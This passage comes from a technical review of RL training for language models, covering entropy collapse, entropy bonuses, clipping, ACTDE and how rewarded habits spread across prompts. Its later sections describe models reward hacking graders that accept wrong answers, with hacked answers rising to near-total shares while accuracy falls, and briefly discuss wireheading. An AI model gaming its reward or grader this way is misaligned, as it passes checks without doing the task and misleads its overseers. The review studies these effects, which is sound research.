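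*Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used a larger coefficient of 0.01. Entropy grew out of control after about 400 steps, and the model's answers suddenly became much longer. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (Cao, Bai and colleagues, 2025) also reports an entropy explosion with a plain bonus.

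The effect on test scores is less clear. The table gives accuracy averaged over six sets of mathematics problems, and pass@32 on AIME 2024.

| Study and model | Accuracy, GRPO | Accuracy, with bonus | Pass@32, GRPO | Pass@32, with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 45.5 | 47.8 | 59.8 | 50.1 |
| Xu and colleagues, Qwen3-4B-Base | 44.8 | 48.0 | – | – |
| Hao and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 44.2 | 44.5 | – | – |
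| Cao and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 34.9 | 40.8 | 56.7 | 70.0 |

The bonus raised average accuracy in every row, though only by 0.3 points in Hao and colleagues' experiment. Pass@32 rose in that experiment but fell by almost ten points in Xu and colleagues' experiment, and it also fell on the three other problem sets they tested. If higher entropy meant a wider range of good answers, pass@32 should have risen in both studies.

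The comparison runs may explain part of the disagreement. In Cao and colleagues' study, GRPO without a bonus lowered average accuracy from the untrained model's 37.8% to 34.9%, so the bonus was compared with a run that had made the model less accurate. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model that Xu and colleagues used, the bonus raised pass@16 on AIME 2024 only from 56.7% to 60.0% and lowered it on two of the six problem sets.

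The AIME figures are also noisy. Pass@k can't fall as k rises when it is measured on the same samples, but with the bonus, Xu and colleagues report 46.9% for eight attempts and 43.9% for sixteen. Cao and colleagues' results contain similar reversals. Each problem counts for 3.3 percentage points.

### Adjusting the coefficient

The right coefficient is hard to find and may change during training, so some trainers adjust it according to the current entropy. In the version that Jin and colleagues tested, the trainer chooses a target entropy. At every step, the coefficient rises by a fixed amount if entropy is below the target and falls by the same amount otherwise. The bonus applies only while entropy is below the target.

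They set the target at either 0.2 or 0.366, the model's entropy before training. With the target at 0.366, entropy first dropped sharply, then recovered and fluctuated around the target. The table compares this method with others, all with four updates per batch. "Maths" is the average over five sets of problems. LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems, and the training data didn't cover programming.

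| Method | Entropy | Maths, accuracy | Maths, pass@64 | LiveCodeBench, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.018 | 45.0 | 71.3 | 12.4 |
| Adaptive bonus, target 0.2 | 0.197 | 43.1 | 72.1 | 7.2 |
| Adaptive bonus, target 0.366 | 0.309 | 45.4 | 73.8 | 6.3 |
| Looser upper clipping | 0.539 | 44.0 | 73.8 | 5.9 |
| Clip-Cov | 0.209 | 45.0 | 75.8 | 7.9 |
| Less weight on positive advantages | 0.187 | 45.7 | 73.2 | 6.9 |
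| Entropy-based advantages | 0.017 | 45.5 | 71.0 | 11.8 |

With the higher target, the adaptive bonus kept entropy about 17 times as high as plain GRPO did. Accuracy on mathematics rose by 0.4 points and pass@64 by 2.5, but accuracy on programming problems roughly halved. One likely reason for the drop is that Jin and colleagues sampled test answers at a temperature of 1, so a more spread-out policy was more likely to pick a bad token.

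The sixth row is a version of Jin and colleagues' own method that also steers towards a target entropy of 0.2. It adjusts the weight of tokens with positive advantages, without adding a bonus. It reached the highest accuracy on mathematics, but the method in the last row came within 0.2 points with almost no entropy left.

That last method gives larger advantages to tokens where the model is uncertain, which its designers intended to encourage exploration. Hao and colleagues explain why it can reduce exploration instead. Updates at uncertain positions change entropy the most, so enlarging them speeds up any existing change in entropy, including a collapse.

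### Looser clipping and rounded numbers

Raising PPO's upper clipping limit is another way to keep entropy up. DAPO raises it from 1.2 to 1.28 times a token's old probability. A token at 1% reaches the usual limit at 1.2%, while a token at 90% can't reach either limit because its probability can't exceed 100%. The upper limit therefore mostly restricts increases in the probability of rare tokens. Those increases would raise entropy, and a higher limit allows more of them.

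The lower clipping limit has the opposite effect. When Jin and colleagues loosened it, so that training could reduce the probability of discouraged tokens further, entropy fell to 0.016. Tightening it left entropy at 0.047. Removing both limits gave an entropy of 0.067, higher than with standard clipping, and accuracy on mathematics was unchanged at 45.0%.

Loosening the upper clipping limit doesn't steer entropy toward a set level, so entropy can rise too far. In Jin and colleagues' run, it ended well above its starting level. Wu and colleagues designed their quantile baseline to address the same problem. Petrenko and colleagues found that DAPO's entropy collapsed in some set-ups and climbed in others, and traced part of the difference to numerical rounding.

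Common training software rounds each token's new and old log-probabilities to bfloat16, a 16-bit format with two or three significant digits, before calculating the probability ratio used for clipping. Petrenko and colleagues prove that this rounding makes the ratio too high on average. In their measurements, tokens reached the upper clipping limit more often and the lower limit less often than with full precision. Both changes favour lower entropy, so rounding partly undoes the effect of DAPO's looser upper limit.

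The average error seems too small to explain this alone. For a token with a probability of about 0.7%, bfloat16 stores log-probabilities in steps of about 0.03, so the calculated ratio changes in steps of about 3%. If the two rounding errors are independent, they bias the ratio upward by only about 0.01% on average. The 3% steps may matter more than this bias.

When Petrenko and colleagues calculated the ratio without this rounding and trained in float16, a more finely graded 16-bit format, DAPO's entropy rose instead of collapsing. They tested an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent completes tasks using simulated apps. They made both changes at once, so the test doesn't show how much each contributed. Float16 also brought the probabilities calculated during training closer to those used to generate the answers, which removes another source of error.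 Some reported cases of entropy collapse may therefore be caused more by the software than by the algorithm.

### Building the bonus into the advantage

Calculating an exact entropy bonus requires keeping the logits of the whole vocabulary in memory. Petrenko and colleagues avoid this with Regulated Entropy Policy Optimization (REPO), which uses only the log-probability of the sampled token. It subtracts

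β · (ln π(a) − average ln π)

from the token's advantage, so rare tokens get a higher advantage and common ones a lower one. This is the adjusted reward from the start of this section, and Petrenko and colleagues show that one version is equivalent to an entropy bonus estimated from samples. A second version, REPO-R, makes β proportional to the size of the token's original advantage. Its correction therefore vanishes when every answer in a group earns the same reward, whereas an ordinary bonus keeps acting.

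A controller doubles the strength of the correction when entropy is below its initial level and halves it when entropy is above. If the strength is small enough, the controller can reverse the correction's sign to push entropy down. ADAPO, a second method in the paper, instead adjusts DAPO's upper clipping limit between 1.2 and 1.32, changing the limit's margin above 1 by 5% at a time.

Both methods kept entropy steady and scored higher than the algorithms they modify, GRPO and DAPO. Across training runs, checkpoints also tended to have higher test accuracy if entropy had been high throughout training up to that point. This correlation was clearer on AppWorld than on AIME problems, but it doesn't establish that entropy caused the improvement, because the algorithms differ in other ways too.

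The study's best AppWorld result came from a method with no entropy control. A 32-billion-parameter model trained using REINFORCE with a leave-one-out baseline, in float16 and on fresh samples only, solved 79% of the standard test tasks and 71% of the harder ones. Using only fresh samples avoids the extra entropy loss from reusing batches, which may be more effective than compensating for that loss afterwards.

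### Balancing the updates

Xu and colleagues' method, On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization (OPEFO), adds no bonus. It uses a formula adapted from Hao and colleagues to estimate how each token's update will change entropy. Let U be the total estimated increase in a batch and D the total estimated decrease. OPEFO multiplies the updates that raise entropy by 1 + λ and those that lower it by 1 − λ, where

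λ = (D − U) / (D + U)

If D is 3 and U is 1, then λ is 0.5 and both totals become 1.5, so the estimated net change in entropy is zero. The policy can still learn by moving probability from worse answers to better ones, as long as its spread stays about the same. Entropy can drift anyway, because the estimate is approximate.

Entropy stayed stable in the experiments. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. "Fresh samples only" means one update per batch, compared with eight in standard GRPO.

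| Method | Entropy during training | Accuracy, six sets | AIME 2024, pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Near zero | 45.5 | 65.6 |
| GRPO, fresh samples only | Near zero | 50.1 | 66.5 |
| Bonus of 0.01 | Explodes late in training | 47.8 | 54.9 |
| Looser upper clipping | Partly preserved, oscillates | 49.8 | 63.3 |
| OPEFO | Stable | 52.4 | 68.4 |

OPEFO also uses only fresh samples, so the fair comparison is with the second row, which it beats by 2.3 points in accuracy and 1.9 in pass@64. With Qwen3-4B-Base, OPEFO's accuracy was 1.8 points higher. Xu and colleagues chose each method's best checkpoint by its average score on the same six problem sets, so all the accuracy figures are probably somewhat too high.

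The size of λ raises a further question. Xu and colleagues describe a severe imbalance between updates that raise and lower entropy, but they give the average λ over training as 0.001, which means that D exceeded U by only about 0.2%. Fixing λ at 0.001 gave an accuracy of 49.8%, no better than fresh samples alone. Any benefit must therefore come from how λ varies between batches. (Their ablation table makes the fixed setting look like an improvement because it lists standard GRPO's scores under the label for fresh samples.)

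### High entropy without more alternatives

These methods show that trainers can keep entropy up. The usual measure averages the entropy of individual tokens, so it does not measure whether useful alternative behaviours also survive.

A model can have higher entropy than another while using fewer approaches to a problem. A model that always uses algebra but words the solution in eight equally likely ways has an entropy of ln 8, or about 2.1. That is three times the entropy of a model that uses algebra half the time and geometry the other half, each with fixed wording (ln 2, or about 0.7).

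Cao and colleagues use *semantic entropy*, a measure that ignores wording. They sample several responses, group those with the same final answer, and calculate the entropy of the groups. The first model would score zero, but so would the second, since both of its methods lead to the same answer. They use the measure only to arrange training problems from easy to hard, so their results don't show how training changes it.

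In Jin and colleagues' runs with fixed bonuses, entropy closely tracked the variety of word sequences in the model's answers, with an average rank correlation of 0.88. But its correlation with pass@64 was weaker, between 0.13 and 0.59 on the five sets of mathematics problems. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, four of those five correlations were negative.

In Xu and colleagues' experiment, the model trained with GRPO on fresh samples had almost no entropy, yet it solved 66.5% of the AIME 2024 problems within 64 attempts. The model trained with an entropy bonus had far more entropy and solved 54.9%. Low entropy therefore doesn't prove that a model has lost the ability to find correct answers, and a bonus can raise entropy without adding correct answers. Neither result shows whether the model kept several correct approaches to the same problem, since one correct attempt out of 64 counts as solving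 it.

Petrenko and colleagues came closer to testing whether a model keeps alternatives available. They trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on either mathematics or AppWorld, then continued training its best checkpoint on the other task, with three runs per method. Models first trained with GRPO did much worse in the second stage than those first trained with DAPO or REPO-R, which had kept more entropy. Because the second task was new, the test doesn't show whether an entropy bonus would help a model abandon an entrenched answer to a question it had already been trained on.

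## An advantage rule that makes reinforcement finite

KL penalties and entropy bonuses add a term to the objective. Turner and Einhorn (2023), in *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, propose changing the advantage instead. They object that ordinary policy-gradient methods let a model receive unlimited reinforcement from one kind of event, such as a reward for mentioning weddings. Under their alternative, each kind of event provides only a fixed total of reinforcement.

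### Weddings and parties

In their example, a model completes the phrase "We had a" with either "wedding", which earns a reward of 1, or "party", which earns 0.5. Each word starts with a probability of 50%. The baseline is a value estimate that starts at zero and then always equals the last reward received. Each update adds the advantage to the logit of the sampled word and leaves the other logit unchanged.

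| Step | Word sampled | Value estimate before | Advantage | Probability of "wedding" after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | wedding | 0 | 1 | 73% |
| 2 | party | 1 | −0.5 | 82% |
| 3 | party | 0.5 | 0 | 82% |
| 4 | wedding | 0.5 | 0.5 | 88% |

After the first step, repeating the previous word changes nothing. Every switch widens the logit gap by 0.5, because a switch to "wedding" raises the logit of "wedding" and a switch to "party" lowers the logit of "party". The model never stops switching entirely, so the gap keeps growing.

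Turner considers this a fault even though "wedding" earns more. He sees reward as a tool for shaping the computations inside a network, and thinks a single situation should produce only a finite amount of shaping. He also worries about exploration. Suppose "We had a party at Chuck-E-Cheese" would earn 2. Once the value estimate is close to 1, an ordinary party has a negative advantage, so the model generates "party" less often and is less likely to discover the better ending. This exploration problem is a form of lock-in, and a ceiling on the logits wouldn't necessarily remove it.

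### What the swinging estimate contributes

Turner and Einhorn trace the unlimited growth to the value estimate, which keeps swinging between 0.5 and 1 throughout training. Sourbut disagrees in *All of Oliver Sourbut's Comments + Replies*, attributing the swings to the estimate's learning rate and denying that they cause the collapse.

A calculation supports him. If the model outputs "wedding" with probability p, it switches words on about 2p(1 − p) of steps. Each switch adds 0.5 to the gap, so the gap grows by about p(1 − p) per step. If the exact mean reward replaces the swinging estimate, the advantage of "wedding" becomes 0.5(1 − p) and that of "party" becomes −0.5p. Weighted by how often the model outputs each word, these advantages also widen the gap by p(1 − p) per step.

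The swings affect only the timing of the gap's growth. With the swinging estimate, the gap jumps at each switch and stays constant in between. With the exact mean, half of the growth comes from many tiny gains for "wedding" and half from rare, larger penalties for "party".

Turner replied that the swings must have caused the collapse in the example, because his own rule converges at the same constant learning rate. But his rule also changes the policy that training moves toward, so comparing the two rules doesn't isolate the effect of the swings. He also thinks a decaying learning rate would probably stop the unlimited growth. If he means the learning rate of the value estimate, this seems unlikely to work, because the average growth is the same even when the estimate has settled exactly on the mean reward.

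The growth is unlimited but logarithmic, as in ordinary policy-gradient training. The probability of "wedding" reaches 99% after about 110 average updates, 99.9% after about 1,000 and 99.99% after about 10,000.

### Subtracting the prediction for the action taken

Turner and Einhorn call their alternative action-conditioned TD error, or ACTDE. (TD stands for temporal difference, a family of methods that learn from the errors in their own predictions.) The learner keeps a separate reward prediction q(a) for each action and subtracts the prediction for the action it took:

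advantage = r(a) − q(a)

If an action has later consequences, the estimated value of the next situation is added to the reward.

Suppose both predictions start at zero and the model samples the same four words as before. The first "wedding" has an advantage of 1, which raises its probability to 73%. The first "party" has an advantage of 0.5, which lowers the probability of "wedding" to 62%. Both predictions are now correct, so the advantages at steps three and four are zero, and the probabilities stay at 62% for "wedding" and 38% for "party".

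The total is finite because the logit and the prediction learn from the same error. Let α be the learning rate of the logits and κ that of the predictions. Each time the model samples a, its logit changes by α(r(a) − q(a)) and its prediction by κ(r(a) − q(a)). The logit therefore always moves α/κ times as far as the prediction. Once the prediction has moved from its initial value q₀(a) to r(a), the logit has risen by (α/κ)(r(a) − q₀(a)) in total, however many samples this took. The policy comes to rest at

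π(a) ∝ π₀(a) · exp((α/κ) · (r(a) − q₀(a)))

where π₀ is the initial policy. With equal learning rates and predictions that start at zero, this is π₀(a) · exp(r(a)), the best policy under a KL penalty with β = 1 and the initial policy as the reference model. More generally, κ/α plays the role of β. If the predictions learned at a tenth of the speed of the logits, "wedding" would settle at 99.3% instead of 62%.

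ACTDE removes the advantage of being common, so D and E, the two equally good answers from earlier, would keep their ratio of 2.5 to 1. In the first example, B would still become more likely even though A earns more, as it does under a KL penalty with β at 1. ACTDE would not undo lock-in either. If B's logit were 10 above A's, the two rewards would narrow the gap only to 9.6.

ACTDE would also end random drift. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, prove that when every answer earns a reward of 1 and the trainer subtracts no baseline, this drift lowers expected entropy, under a condition on how entropy varies along each update. Under ACTDE with equal learning rates, each answer's logit would rise by 1 in total and then stop. Even if a grader made random mistakes, the logit would fluctuate with the prediction and could not drift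 indefinitely.

These results depend on the simplified update, which changes only the sampled action's logit. REINFORCE also changes the other logits. If we use its full update in the wedding example, with both learning rates at 1, training still stops after the model has sampled each word once, but the final probabilities depend on the order and no longer exactly match the KL optimum. "Wedding" ends at 57% if the model samples it first and at 68% if it samples "party" first.

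A KL penalty also keeps comparing the policy with the reference model, so it pulls back a policy that has drifted from it. ACTDE stops updating when its predictions are correct. In a language model, training on one prompt can change the answers to another, and ACTDE would have no reference model to pull the policy back towards.

### A finite limit can be very high

The finite limit also applies to *wireheading*, in which an agent takes control of its own reward, though Turner doubts that agents trained with practical algorithms would try it. Turner and Einhorn consider an agent that gets a reward of 10 for eating pizza and 100 for wireheading, and that already wireheads 99% of the time. They calculate that ACTDE would leave it eating pizza 0.02% of the time. The actual figure is far smaller, because a reward difference of 90 puts the probability of pizza at about 10⁻³⁹ even if the two actions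 start out equally likely.

In practice, ACTDE could also entrench wireheading more than ordinary training does. With both learning rates at 0.001 and predictions that start at zero, ACTDE would widen the logit gap to 90 within about 2,000 samples. Average policy-gradient updates at the same learning rate would widen it only to about 12 after a million steps, because the gap's growth slows so much.

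As with a KL penalty, the final policy depends on the scale of the rewards. In another of Turner and Einhorn's examples, the reward is 10 for pizza and 11 for cookies, and ACTDE settles at 27% pizza and 73% cookies. If the rewards were 100 and 110, the policy would choose pizza about once in 22,000 times.

### Why it isn't a baseline

The proof that a baseline has no effect on the average update requires the baseline to be the same for every action. ACTDE's prediction isn't, and subtracting it removes

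Σ π(a) · q(a) · ∇ log π(a) = ∇ Σ π(a) · q(a)

from the average update, with q held fixed on the right-hand side. This is generally not zero. Tucker, Bhupatiraju and colleagues (2018), in *The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning*, give the correct way to subtract an action-dependent baseline, which is to add this term back. ACTDE leaves it out. Once q(a) equals r(a), the missing term is the whole gradient of expected reward, so no push towards higher reward remains.

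Earlier researchers had used action-dependent baselines to make updates less noisy without changing the policy that training aims for. Tucker and colleagues found that on standard simulated control tasks, learned action-dependent baselines reduced noise no more than ordinary ones. The earlier successes came from details in the code that departed from the published methods and biased the updates. Bias can evidently help, but those methods were still meant to maximise reward.

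ACTDE gives up that aim. In the wedding example, the model earns 0.81 on average, and more training would never bring it closer to 1. Sourbut objects that once we know which option is best, we should choose it nearly every time, and gives the example of ice cream and a slap in the face. If the ice cream earns 1, the slap earns 0, and the model starts out equally likely to choose either, ACTDE would train it to choose the slap 27% of the time. Another commenter suggested a robot that earns 0.1 for shelving a box correctly and −10 for potentially injuring a co-worker. If it also started with equal odds, it would still choose the potentially injurious action about once in 24,000 times after training.

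Turner answered that reward builds decision-making circuits and isn't meant to tell the AI what is best. He thinks a line of reasoning doesn't need infinite reinforcement for the AI to reason correctly. This explains why he would accept a policy that doesn't maximise reward, but it doesn't solve the robot's problem, because the policy's probabilities determine how often someone gets hurt.

How much ACTDE changes the policy also depends on how wrong its predictions are at the start. If they are already correct, the policy never changes. Turner and Einhorn see a benefit in this, because a model that quickly learns to predict a high reward for the string "I went to the barn" gets no further reinforcement for it. But a prediction network might also generalize from a few examples and predict a reward of 1 for all correct proofs. The model would then get no reinforcement when it first found a new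 kind of correct proof.

### The prisoner's dilemma experiment

Einhorn tested ACTDE on a very small transformer with three layers, which could only output "cooperate" or "defect". It played a repeated prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for cooperating | Reward for defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 0.5 | 2 |
| Defect | −1.76 | −0.74 |

When each reward counted half as much as the one before, the best strategy was to alternate between cooperating and defecting. After an initial cooperation, alternating earned a total discounted reward of 1.49, compared with 1.26 for always defecting and 1.00 for always cooperating. PPO immediately learned to alternate. Turner and Einhorn count this as mode collapse, though PPO had solved the task by the usual standard.

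ACTDE didn't settle on a single strategy, and its results varied between trials. It generally alternated with high probability at first and then drifted towards a more even mixture. Averaged over ten trials, the probability of alternating rose above 90% and then fell to about 70% after 10,000 epochs. Applying the softmax to the strategies' average returns gives a predicted probability of about 42%.

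After ten thousand epochs, Turner and Einhorn thought the policy might be moving slowly towards either the predicted mixture or a uniform policy, which chooses all strategies equally often. A trial with different rewards made them think the uniform policy was more likely. That would be a serious failure, because the policy would lose everything it had learned from the rewards.

The theory covers only single choices without later consequences. Turner notes that he hadn't analysed sequences of choices and that logits might still grow without limit there. The results were also sensitive to implementation details, including whether the code *whitened* the advantages (rescaled them to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one). Whitening would defeat the purpose of ACTDE, because it magnifies even tiny prediction errors into full-sized updates.

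Turner and Einhorn had also planned to compare PPO and ACTDE on pretrained language models playing text adventures, but the models never learned to play, so the comparison didn't happen. No later test of ACTDE on a language model appears to have been published. When Turner wrote the post, he believed that reinforcement learning from human feedback caused mode collapse in language models. By the time the post appeared, new evidence had made him think this training was less responsible, although he stood by the analysis under its stated assumptions.

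### Later rules with a similar resting point

Other researchers have since proposed rules that stop short of certainty. *Inverse probability scaling*, which *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* introduces, divides each reward by the probability of the answer that earned it. The average update becomes

change in z(a) = α · (r(a) − π(a) · Σ r(b))

which is zero when each answer's probability is proportional to its reward. "Wedding" and "party" would settle at 67% and 33%, and D and E at 50% each. Unlike ACTDE, this rule forgets the initial policy. It doesn't bound every logit, because an answer that earns nothing keeps losing ground. It also gives mediocre answers a lot of probability if there are many of them. If one answer earns 1 and a thousand others earn 0.01 each, the best answer ends up with only 9%.

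In GRPO, the trainer estimates an answer's probability from its share of the group. Suppose a group of eight contains four Ds, two Es and two wrong answers. The scaled rewards are 2 for each D, 4 for each E and 0 for each wrong answer, with a mean of 2. The advantage is therefore zero for D, which already makes up half the group, and positive for E. Sinha, Elango and Liu note in *Expected Return causes Mode collapse in RL* that the method works with algorithms that have no separate critic network, but that it can't replace PPO.

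In a test on a two-dimensional grid with four equally good regions, GRPO put most of its probability on one region despite an entropy bonus, while the scaled version found all four. The scaled version's distance from a distribution proportional to reward was about one-ninth of GRPO's on this grid, but only about 29% smaller than GRPO's on a four-dimensional grid. This measure favours the scaled version, since GRPO doesn't aim for that distribution.

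*FlowRL* (2025) also trains a model to match a distribution defined by the rewards, but in the two-dimensional test the model collapsed onto one region, as it did with GRPO. Training towards a diverse target therefore does not guarantee a diverse result.

Huang and colleagues try to preserve variety without giving up reward. Their *conditional KL* penalty restricts changes in the relative frequencies of correct answers more than changes in their total share. The correct answers D and E would stay close to their original ratio while wrong answers became rarer. The penalty doesn't by itself stop the logit gap between correct and wrong answers from growing.

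## Behaviour rewarded in many contexts

The calculations so far gave each prompt its own logits. In such a policy, a behaviour that always earns full reward on a prompt gets almost no further updates there. But a language model uses the same weights for every prompt, so updates from other prompts can keep strengthening the behaviour. Even without shared weights, an agent can also bring about situations where a strong habit keeps earning reward.

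### Two prompts and one shared parameter

Suppose a model can end its answers with a compliment or leave it out. On each of two prompts, the compliment earns 1 and leaving it out earns 0. The logit gap in favour of the compliment on prompt i is

g(i) = w(i) + s

where w(i) affects only prompt i and s affects both. If p(i) is the probability of the compliment on prompt i, the average updates are

change in w(i) = α · p(i)(1 − p(i))

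change in s = α · (p(1)(1 − p(1)) + p(2)(1 − p(2)))

Suppose the model gives the compliment 99.9% of the time on prompt 1 and 50% of the time on prompt 2. With α at 0.1, the reward on prompt 1 widens that prompt's gap by about 0.0002 per update. The reward on prompt 2 adds 0.025 to the same gap through s, about 125 times as much.

After about 540 updates, the compliment appears in 99% of answers to prompt 2, and the share of answers to prompt 1 without it has fallen from one in 1,000 to about one in 10,000. Training on prompt 1 alone would take about 45,000 updates to achieve the same reduction.

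Growth slows again once both prompts have saturated, because s then gets only tiny updates. How much the compliment's probability rises on prompt 1 depends on how far s must rise to make the compliment common on prompt 2. If the compliment had started at 0.1% on prompt 2, raising it to 99% there would have left fewer than one in 300,000 answers to prompt 1 without it.

Sharing can also weaken a behaviour. If only answers without the compliment earned a reward on prompt 2, each update from that prompt would initially lower s by 0.025. At that rate, prompt 2 would weaken the compliment on prompt 1 about 125 times as fast as prompt 1's reward strengthened it.

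Real networks have no single parameter s. Instead, the effect of one update on another answer depends on how much their gradients overlap. For a small step, the change in the log-probability of answer y to prompt x, after training on answer y′ to prompt x′, is approximately

α · advantage(y′) · (∇ log π(y | x) · ∇ log π(y′ | x′))

where the dot between the gradients is a dot product. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) uses this kind of analysis to explain why reinforcement learning makes models more confident, and attributes the effect to similar internal representations of different examples. The overlap can also strengthen the wrong action. *Gradient Coupling* (2025) reports that GRPO made flawed actions more likely even though their expected advantage was negative, mainly because their gradients resembled those of good actions.

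### A wrong answer that works on every problem

Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, tested the effect of sharing a rewarded wrong answer across problems, using a task small enough to calculate every probability exactly. A transformer with about 102,000 parameters answered the 64 multiplication problems from 2 × 2 to 9 × 9 by choosing among all 100 two-digit strings. For each problem, the grader accepted the correct product and one designated wrong answer. The designated wrong answer was different for every problem at one extreme and the same for all 64 at the other, and the grader's false-positive rate was the same in both cases.

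After supervised training that included a few of the accepted wrong answers, the model was correct 44% of the time. Its *hack share*, the fraction of the probability on accepted answers that went to wrong ones, was 12.8% when averaged over problems. Correct answers and accepted wrong answers earn the same reward, so the best policy under a KL penalty would leave the hack share at 12.8%, and any change has to come from how training proceeds.

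With the mean reward as the baseline, a wrong answer has an advantage of 1 − V where the grader accepts it and −V where the grader rejects it, where V is the pass rate. Suppose the model gives this answer equally often on every problem, and all problems affect one another equally. If the grader accepts it on a fraction u of the problems, the shared push on its logit is proportional to

u · (1 − V) − (1 − u) · V = u − V

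The pass rate started at about 48%. At that rate, the push is +0.27 if the grader accepts the answer on three quarters of the problems and −0.23 if it accepts the answer on one quarter. Once the pass rate reaches 90%, the push for an answer accepted on three quarters of the problems is −0.15. Sharing can therefore strengthen a hack early in training and weaken it later.

The table shows the average change in hack share over ten runs, in percentage points.

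| Training of the shared model | A different wrong answer for each problem | The same wrong answer for all 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Adam, learning rate 0.001 | −10.2 | +2.8 |
| Adam, learning rate 0.003 | −9.8 | +60.0 |
| GRPO, groups of eight | −10.3 | +66.3 |
| Plain SGD, learning rate 0.3 | −7.7 | +86.7 |

With plain SGD, when every problem had a different wrong answer, the hack share ended at 5.1% and accuracy at 92.6%. When all problems had the same wrong answer, the hack share ended at 100% and accuracy at 0%, but the grader still passed 98.7% of answers. Because reward had almost saturated, the updates would shrink and help to preserve the hack.

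The first Adam row is much weaker evidence of amplification. One of the ten runs ended with a hack share of 56%, but the median was 11%, slightly below the starting level. At learning rates of 0.01 and above, Adam increased even the hacks that worked on only one problem, so whether the hack share rose or fell depended on the learning rate. But at every learning rate where training converged, the hack share ended higher when the grader accepted the same wrong answer everywhere.

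Li and colleagues also trained a policy with separate parameters for each problem, and its hack share hardly depended on how many problems had the same accepted wrong answer. This comparison is uneven because the separate policy had reached a pass rate of only 53% at the SGD setting in the table. A better control gave each problem its own copy of the transformer. Each time the number of problems with the same wrong answer doubled, the hack share rose by 2.1 points in the shared model but only 0.2 points in the copies. When all 64 problems had the same wrong answer, the copies' hack share fell by 9 points and their accuracy reached 95.9%.

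By the simple formula, a hack should grow at the start only if the grader accepts it on at least 48% of problems. In the experiments, the hack share began to rise at acceptance rates of about 7% with SGD and 27% with GRPO. One reason for these lower thresholds is that supervised training had taught each wrong answer mainly on problems where the grader accepted it, so the model seldom gave it where it would be penalised. In another experiment, the model made the same mistake about equally often on every problem, and only the grader's response to it varied. Even when the grader accepted the mistake on half of the problems, the shared model's hack share fell by 6.9 points more than that of the policy with separate parameters.

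This matters for fixing a grader. In another test, the model had learned one wrong answer that the grader rewarded on every problem, and a separate wrong answer for each problem that was rewarded only there. Correcting the grader to reject the shared answer removed exactly as many grading errors as correcting it to reject all the others. But after training with Adam at a learning rate of 0.001, accuracy was 98.7% with the shared answer rejected and 90.9% with the others rejected. At 0.003, the difference grew to 38 points. Only this larger difference clearly depended on sharing parameters across problems, because a policy with separate parameters also showed a difference of 6 points.

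A KL penalty made results worse when every problem had a different wrong answer. Without the penalty, training with Adam reduced the hack share. Setting β to 0.3 returned the hack share to its starting level and lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. The higher hack share alone would limit accuracy to about 87%. The rest of the loss is consistent with the penalty leaving some probability on answers that the grader rejects. The same penalty should help where sharing would amplify a hack, but at the learning rate in this test, the universal hack grew little on average even without a penalty.

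The formula for the shared push explains only part of the effect between problems. A version that used the model's measured gradients and probabilities predicted the direction of that effect in 70% of measurements on individual problems, and effects it left out were about as large as those it included. The experiment used a tiny model, and the shared mistake was an identical two-digit string. Li and colleagues leave open whether the same measure can predict which mistakes grow in a full-sized language model.

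### Habits that spread in larger models

In ChatGPT, a rewarded habit spread beyond the context in which it was rewarded. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces its models' frequent mentions of goblins and gremlins to a reward for following a "Nerdy" personality prompt. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI checked, this reward tended to be higher for answers containing these words than for other answers to the same problem. OpenAI applied the reward only with the Nerdy prompt, but during training mentions rose by nearly the same relative proportion without the prompt as with it.

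A shared parameter would produce this pattern. When a behaviour is rare, adding the same amount to its logit in two contexts multiplies its probability by about the same factor in both. The behaviour can still be much more common in one context than in the other. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of the goblin mentions, about 78 times as many per response as the rest. In the notation of the two-prompt example, s rose everywhere while w(i) remained much higher for the Nerdy prompt.

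The investigation didn't include a comparison run without the reward, and the habit could also have spread through supervised training data. OpenAI found many examples of the creature words in that data for GPT-5.5, and describes a loop in which a model's own answers become training data. GPT-5.5 mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did, even though OpenAI never released it with the Nerdy personality, so removing that personality's prompt wasn't enough. OpenAI also removed the reward that favoured the words and filtered the words from later training data, but GPT-5.5 had already begun training.

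*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) measures how a reward hack grows on test prompts. GRPO training lasted 20 rounds, with two prompts per round and eight answers to each prompt. The share of test answers that the grader accepted rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that was actually correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. All five runs showed this pattern. Training on at most 40 prompts was therefore enough to change behaviour across the test set. However, hacked answers already made up 56% of accepted answers before GRPO began, so the result is weak evidence about how a rare hack would start.

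Developers might be able to predict how rewarded behaviour spreads between prompts. *SimHack* (2026) models how rewards on some training prompts change the rates of correct and hacked answers on all the others. The model has separate numbers for each prompt's influence on other prompts and their influence on it, so two prompts can affect each other unequally.

### When contexts need different behaviour

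So far, the same behaviour earned a reward in several contexts. Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019), in *Ray Interference*, studied two contexts that needed different actions. The policy had one parameter for each context and a shared parameter that favoured one action or the other. Let J₁ and J₂ be the probabilities of the correct action in the two contexts, and let k = J(1 − J) for each. With small average updates, they change at the rates

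dJ₁/dt = 2k₁² − k₁k₂

dJ₂/dt = 2k₂² − k₁k₂

If J₁ is 50% and J₂ is 10%, J₁ rises while J₂ falls, even though the second context has much more left to learn, because the first context produces larger updates to the shared parameter. Once J₁ is close to 100%, those updates fade, so saturation ends the first context's control of the parameter and J₂ can recover. But by then J₂ may have fallen so low that the model rarely samples the correct action in the second context, and learning there can stall for a long time.

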